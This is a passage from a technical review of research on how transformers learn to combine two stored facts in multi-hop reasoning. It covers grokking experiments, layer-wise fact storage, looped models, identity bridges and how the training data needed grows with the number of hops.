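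To test this, the researchers assigned an animal to each of 20 real cities and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo is paired with the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo 7B on both the "dax" facts and the "wug" facts they imply for 80 people, then on only the "dax" facts for 20 new people, and tested whether it could infer the new people's animals.

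The model did much better when it learned the first 80 people's facts before the implications, or mixed with them, than when it learned the implications first. It learned the training statements equally well in every order. Performance still improved slightly when the implications came first, so some other mechanism must contribute.

A second experiment looked for the learned structure in the weights. The researchers trained the model on facts F, and then on their implications. They took the weight change from the second stage and added it to another copy of the model, which had learned different facts F′ about the same people:

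W(grafted) = W(F′) + [W(F, then implications) − W(F)]

The grafted model should give the animals that matched the old facts if the weight change contained only memorised answers, and those that matched the new facts if it contained a general way to get from city to animal. The average rank of the animals that matched the new facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control using the weight change from a model trained on the implications alone, that rank was 8.38. The grafted model ranked the animals that matched the old facts at 3.30, better than chance, so the weight change also contained some memorised answers.

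These experiments help narrow down why Balesni's models failed with two invented facts. The animal task also uses two invented links, one from a new person to Tokyo and the other from Tokyo to the tiger. But the models knew Tokyo from pretraining, and each city had already been the bridge for about four training people on average. In Balesni's experiments, Hay was an invented person whom no two-hop training example had used as a bridge. Familiarity with the bridge, training on examples that used it as a bridge, or both could explain the difference.

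The effects depend heavily on how the model is trained. At a learning rate of 0.00001, OLMo 7B learned the facts but was much worse at drawing the two-hop conclusions than at 0.000003. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the same general effects, but more weakly, and did worse when the new fact was the second hop. Average rank is also a less strict measure than accuracy, since a model can rank the right answer near the top and still give a wrong one.

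Facts from pretraining may differ in the same way. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates "active" facts, which support inferences beyond their own recall, from "inert" facts, which a model can recall but not use for such inferences on a given task. The best sign that a fact was active was whether a simple linear method could read it from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning. This predicted generalisation better than recall did, and still predicted it after the researchers controlled for recall and for how often the subject appeared in text.

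That study tested statistical inferences, such as whether a model that had learned to link Paris with a crab would extend the link to Munich, so the result may not apply to two-hop questions. If it does, the compositionality gap would include both failures caused by inert facts and failures to combine active ones, because a fact counts as known whenever the model can recall it.

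## What models trained from scratch learn about combining facts

Any fine-tuning experiment on a pretrained model starts with whatever the model learned from its original text, which nobody can fully list. To control everything a model learns from, researchers train small transformers from scratch on invented facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) generated 2,000 entities and 200 relations. They gave each entity 20 of the relations, each pointing to another entity chosen at random, for a total of 40,000 single facts. Every entity and relation is an arbitrary token, so its name gives no clue to the answer. In this format, the Imagine question would be three tokens, "Imagine", "performer" and "spouse", and the model would have to predict "Yoko Ono".

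The training set contained all 40,000 single facts and a much larger number of two-hop examples. Wang and colleagues built the two-hop examples from only 95 percent of the facts, which they call in-distribution. The other 5 percent, the out-of-distribution facts, appear in training only on their own. The terms can mislead, because the model learns both kinds of fact almost perfectly.

After about 14,000 training steps, the eight-layer model got more than 99 percent of the training set right, but its accuracy on new two-hop questions was still no higher than 9.2 percent, even when both facts were in-distribution. Its accuracy on these questions eventually rose to nearly 100 percent, but this took about 50 times as many steps as fitting the training set. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. On questions that chained two out-of-distribution facts, the model did not improve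 even after 2 million steps.

### A second copy of each fact

After grokking, the model's layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and store the bridge entity in the hidden state at the first relation, "performer". The layers above combine this state with the second relation to look up the target entity. Wang and colleagues traced these steps with activation patching on 300 training examples.

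When grokking began, the logit lens could already decode the bridge entity at layer 5, but the state there had only a very weak effect on the answer. That effect grew as accuracy on new questions rose. The bridge entity was probably decodable so early because "Imagine, performer" is also a complete single-fact question whose answer is John Lennon, so the model computes his name at that position whether or not another relation follows. A decodable bridge entity was therefore not a sign that this model was combining facts.

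Wang and colleagues explain grokking by the amount that each solution has to store. One of their training sets had 7.2 two-hop examples for every in-distribution fact, or 273,600 in all. A model that memorises must store these and the 40,000 single facts, a total of 313,600 items. A model that combines facts needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Training included weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters and so favours the solution that needs less storage.

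If this account is right, more two-hop examples per fact should make grokking happen sooner, and they did. With 18 examples per fact, the model answered 96.7 percent of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training set. Enlarging the dataset without changing the ratio of examples to facts did not have this effect, but stronger weight decay did speed up grokking.

The need for two copies also explains why the model fails on out-of-distribution facts. The lower layers store every fact, because the model has to answer single-fact questions. The upper layers only have to store facts that some training example uses as its second hop, and no example uses an out-of-distribution fact that way. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the bridge entity still forms normally at layer 5 in these questions. Unlike in the late-resolution hypothesis, the bridge entity forms early enough,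 but the upper layers never learned the fact for the second hop.

The difficulty comes from chaining facts, as a different task shows. The researchers trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, for example by age, which also takes two facts. The model can look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. After grokking, it could also compare entities using out-of-distribution facts.

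### Which of the two facts has to be familiar

Because both facts in Wang and colleagues' hardest questions were out-of-distribution, the results could not show which one caused the failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated the two. They built their data in the same way, trained an eight-layer model for 3.5 million steps, and tested it on four sets of new questions. In the names of the sets, I stands for an in-distribution fact and O for an out-of-distribution one, with the first hop first:

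| Test set | First fact combined in training | Second fact combined in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| OI | No | Yes | Over 80% |
| IO | Yes | No | Almost zero |
| OO | No | No | Almost zero |

The model could use a fact it had never combined with another before as the first hop, but not as the second. It could recall every individual fact in all four sets, so by the usual definition its compositionality gap was close to zero on the first set and close to 100 percent on the last two.

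The abilities also appeared in a fixed order. The model first memorised its training examples, then generalised to II questions, and much later to OI questions. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), from which Zhang and colleagues took the mixed test sets, describes the same three stages. It also reports that successful reasoning correlates with clustering in the hidden states, measured by how closely they point in the same direction.

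Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model represents a bridge entity in the same way however it reaches that entity. In terms of the Imagine example, their entity-patching test works like this:

1. Run the model on a two-hop training example, "Imagine, performer, spouse".
2. Run it on a single fact that leads to the same bridge entity, such as "Sean Lennon, father".
3. Copy the layer-5 state for John Lennon from the single-fact run into the two-hop run, in place of the original state.
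4. Check whether the model still answers "Yoko Ono".

Early in training, the model usually failed to give the right answer after the swap, so its representation of Lennon depended on how the question led to him. States taken from in-distribution facts began to produce the right answer at about the time accuracy on II questions rose. States from out-of-distribution facts began to do so later, as accuracy on OI questions rose. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the model relies on that state. The researchers also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, to make sure the target entity was not already present there.

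The match in timing between patching success and OI accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Copying in the state from "Sean Lennon, father" in effect creates the two-hop question "Sean Lennon, father, spouse". If the father fact is out-of-distribution, this is an OI question, so the two measures should rise together almost by construction. The test does show that the layer-5 state carries what the second hop needs from the first, but not why the representations became alike.

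### Why learning a fact need not teach the second hop

Because the bridge entity is well formed, the failures on IO and OO questions arise in the upper layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to single-fact training, in which the model can answer correctly every time without its upper layers learning to look up a fact. When the model learns "John Lennon, spouse", the lower layers retrieve Yoko Ono, and the upper layers only have to turn her representation into the output word. In the two-hop question, the upper layers receive a representation of John Lennon and have to look up his spouse themselves.

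To test the idea, the researchers looked for a single matrix W that predicts the final hidden state h_final from the state h_ℓ after an earlier layer ℓ at the same position:

h_final ≈ W h_ℓ

W was fitted on some examples and tested on others. For single facts, its predictions were nearly perfect from layer 5 onwards, so the upper layers apply little more than a fixed conversion. For two-hop questions, measured at the second relation, the fit was clearly worse at layer 5 and improved over the later layers.

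Zhang and colleagues read the poorer fit as a sign that the upper layers perform a nonlinear computation in two-hop questions. A simpler explanation is that at layer 5 the bridge entity is still at the first relation's position, so the state at the second relation lacks the information that determines the answer. No function of that state alone, linear or nonlinear, could predict the answer well. The result therefore shows that the second lookup comes after layer 5, but not what kind of computation it is.

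A test that blocked attention in windows of three layers supports the account more directly. For single facts, blocking the relation from attending to the entity in the lower layers hurt accuracy badly, but doing so in layers 6 to 8 had only a minor effect. For two-hop questions, blocking the second relation from attending to the first made almost no difference in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8. So the model retrieves the same kind of fact in different layers depending on the question, and learning to retrieve it in one set of layers does not teach the model to retrieve it in the other.

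The four test sets also help classify the results of fine-tuning on invented facts. Balesni and colleagues' held-out triplets were OO questions, since no training example had combined either fact with another, and the models failed. Feng and colleagues in effect asked OI questions when they linked new people to cities that had already served as bridges in training, and OLMo 7B did much better. These models had been pretrained before learning the invented facts, so the parallel suggests a shared cause but doesn't prove one.

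### Training the upper layers and looping the model

If the upper layers fail only because they never learned to look up certain facts, training them on those facts in the right form should fix the failure. Zhang and colleagues collected the layer-5 states that represent each entity and relation, fed them in pairs directly into layer 6, and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the right target. This training used the out-of-distribution single facts and no new two-hop examples. Accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially.

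This is good evidence for the diagnosis, because the intervention changed only the facts stored in the upper layers. It is less useful as a general remedy, since the researchers had to know which facts were missing and where the model forms its bridge entities. They also had to alternate the extra training with ordinary training to preserve the model's other abilities.

A looped model avoids the need for a second copy. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so that the output of the first pass goes through the same layers again. A fact that the model learns for the first hop is then also available for the second. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing parameters across layers helped with out-of-distribution facts. Zhang and colleagues tested looped models in the style of GPT-2 and Llama, on invented facts and on real ones from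 Wikidata:

| Looped model and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, invented facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama style, invented facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 style, Wikidata facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama style, Wikidata facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The size of the improvement is uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives lower figures for the looped model, about 80 percent on OI questions and 60 percent on OO questions. Still, 60 percent is far above the standard model's near-zero accuracy on OO questions. Depth also mattered, since a looped model with only four layers reached about 10 percent on OO questions.

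Sharing parameters helps only if the second pass receives the bridge entity in a form it can use. The researchers compared the state that represents the bridge entity at layer 5 with the layer-1 state of the same entity when it appears as an input. The cosine similarity was −0.003 in the standard model, so the two states were essentially unrelated, and 0.81 in the looped model. This is close to a direct test of Balesni and colleagues' explanation that a model fails because it represents the bridge entity differently as an output and as an input. The two forms did differ in the standard model, and the looped model, where they were similar, also answered far more questions.

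The looped model, however, both gives the upper layers every fact and makes the two forms more similar. Zhang and colleagues tried to get the same effect without sharing parameters, by feeding the input vectors of all the single facts directly into the upper four layers as extra training. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent on IO questions but was only about 6 percent on OI and 4 percent on OO. Training the two halves of the model separately on the single facts kept IO accuracy high and raised OI to 25 percent and OO to 15 percent. The missing facts therefore seem to account for the IO failures, but when the first fact is unfamiliar too, the model also needs a consistent representation of the bridge entity.

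Looping is not a complete solution, as the OO column shows. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier work on the same kind of data reached nearly 100 percent on OO questions by training the model to write out the bridge entity.

### Identity bridges

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, found another way to bring the two forms together. They added identity bridges, which are training examples that map an entity to itself, such as "John Lennon, is, John Lennon". They proved that in a very simple model, two-hop reasoning emerges with identity bridges and fails without them.

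Their model has one attention step followed by a linear output layer. Each input is an entity and a relation, and all the input vectors are perpendicular to each other. Write a for the source entity, b for the bridge and c for the target. The training set contains three kinds of example:

- First hop: a, r1 → b
- Second hop: b, r2 → c
- Identity bridge: b, r3 → b

The test input is (a, r2), and the correct answer is c. The model multiplies each input vector by a matrix V and gives an answer k a high score if the result points in the same direction as a vector w_k. Training first adjusts the attention step, which includes V, while the vectors w_k keep their random starting values. It then adjusts the output layer while V stays fixed.

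A simplified version of the argument needs only a few lines. Each example pushes V times its entity towards the w of its answer, and because the inputs are perpendicular, examples about one entity hardly affect another. Without identity bridges, the result is roughly

Va ∝ w_b and Vb ∝ w_c

In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the model represents a and b in unrelated ways. Now add the identity bridges, and repeat them and the first-hop examples κ times for every second-hop example:

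Va ∝ κ w_b and Vb ∝ κ w_b + w_c

If the w vectors have equal length, the cosine similarity between Va and Vb is κ / √(κ² + 1). This is 0.71 for κ = 1 and 0.95 for κ = 3, and it approaches 1 as κ grows. When κ is large, Va and Vb point in nearly the same direction, so an output layer then trained to answer c for b and r2 gives nearly the same answer for a and r2.

Xu and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer and GPT-2 on data of this form, with κ = 3:

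| Model | Identity bridges | Similarity of source and bridge | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer | Yes | 0.91 | 100% |
| One-layer | No | 0.01 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 0.96 | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 | No | 0.02 | 0% |

The proof also requires very long vectors, small initial parameters and a small learning rate, but the form of the question limits it more. The test input leaves out the first relation, as in "the spouse of Imagine". The model answers "Yoko Ono" because it has learned to treat Imagine as another name for John Lennon. This works only because each source has a single bridge. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, each entity has 20 relations, so it would have to resemble about 20 different bridges at once.

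Identity bridges are also not necessary outside this setting. The standard models trained by Wang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues learned to answer new II questions without them. Those models were trained on many two-hop examples, whereas the models in *Feature Resemblance* were trained on none.

### What additional hops cost

How many two-hop examples a model needs, and how many more it would need for longer chains, was the question behind Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on invented facts about people, written as English sentences, with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Their larger dataset had 500 people and 20 relations. They trained a separate model for each chain length and increased the number of training questions in fixed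 steps until the model got more than 80 percent of new questions right:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions when the model succeeded | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

Each extra hop multiplied the number of training questions needed by ten. With half as many people and relations, the number rose fivefold and then fourfold. Yao and colleagues conclude that the requirement grows exponentially, although three chain lengths are limited evidence for that. They also tested widely spaced numbers of questions. The four-hop model got 6.3 percent right with one million questions and 100 percent with two million, so the true threshold could be anywhere between them. For two hops, the smallest number they tried was 20,000, so the true requirement may be lower.

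The growth seems to come from the number of combinations of relations rather than the length of the chain. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, the model learned the task from 20,000 examples. Each chain still had four facts, but the number of possible questions was the same as for two hops.

A model that learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, succeeded with 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Mixing in the shorter questions from the start helped much less. The model trained in stages learned the early lookups in its lower layers first, then added the later ones in higher layers.

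Longer chains also used more layers. Yao and colleagues replaced hidden states in the four-hop model with states from questions that differed in one entity. Changing the first bridge entity had the most effect in layer 1, changing the second had an effect in layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities had an effect in deeper layers. Because each lookup needs the result of the one before it, a chain can be too long for the number of layers in the model.

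They also proved a lower limit on the number of layers L:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here k is the number of hops, p is the number of bits in each stored number, d is the length of a hidden state and H is the number of attention heads. The theorem assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the source entity, and it holds for the hardest possible set of relations. The relations come before the source entity in the prompt, so what the model computes about them can reach the last few tokens only through attention. The right side of the formula comes from a limit on how much information attention can carry.

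For practical models, this limit is extremely weak. With 32-bit numbers, a hidden state of length 768 and 12 heads, the denominator is about 2.4 million, so the theorem would allow one layer to handle chains of up to 2.4 million hops. The theorem shows that the number of layers required must eventually grow with k, but the evidence that real models use extra layers for each hop comes from the experiments.

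### From controlled models to large ones

Experiments on these small models show that a transformer can learn two facts perfectly, form the bridge entity correctly and on time, and still be unable to combine the facts. Researchers can also switch one cause of this failure on and off by choosing which facts appear in training compositions or by sharing parameters between layers. No study of a commercial model offers that kind of control. But the experiments cannot show how often the same cause produces errors in a model trained on web text.

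A major uncertainty is how often ordinary text uses a fact as the second step of a chain. Zhang and colleagues estimate that grokking needs more than about 5.4 two-hop examples per single fact, and cite a ratio of only about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a question set built from Wikipedia and Wikidata. To get a workable ratio from real facts, they had to select a dense part of Wikidata around 100 well-connected people. But web text is far more varied than these datasets. It repeats facts in many wordings and often states their consequences without marking them as such, which might train the upper layers in ways that a list of two-hop questions does not.

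The training datasets for these small models also separate familiar from unfamiliar facts much more sharply than web text does. Each fact either appears in two-hop examples or never does, while a fact on the web may be used that way twice or ten thousand times. The small models' results therefore suggest that a large model's success should depend on how often its training text has used the second fact to complete a chain, even among facts it recalls equally well. Researchers could test this on models with public training data, such as OLMo. Feng and colleagues' result for OLMo 7B is consistent with this prediction, since the model recalled new facts stored only in its first 24 layers but made little use of them as the second hop.

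Allen-Zhu (2025) tested what web text teaches models about combining facts in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2. He trained transformers and other language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of filtered web text, then gave them a very short two-hop test. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and pairs each with a new person born in the same year. The model then has to complete a sentence with the birth year of one of the new people. Picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

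The 8-billion-parameter transformers, trained on one trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent accuracy, and every other model stayed within 5 points of chance, which was one third. If a model follows the link in a share q of cases and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is q + (1 − q)/3, so 50 percent means it followed the link in about a quarter of cases. Most of the 8-billion-parameter models' advantage over chance disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. All the models scored at least 99 percent when the prompt stated the requested birth year directly and contained no unrelated text, so they could retrieve individual facts.

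This test measures a different skill from recalling two stored facts, because both facts are in the prompt. The model can reach them through attention, so a missing copy in the upper layers cannot explain the failure. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of reasoning over a prompt early in pretraining, but he did not train models on such a mixture to test this. The recommendation fits the finding that small models learn to combine facts when their training data contains many combinations.

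The low scores also do not show that models of this size can't do better. Llama 3 8B had some success when Balesni and colleagues listed the facts for eleven invented triplets in its prompt. Meta trained the closely related Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models, so the skill may emerge later in training.
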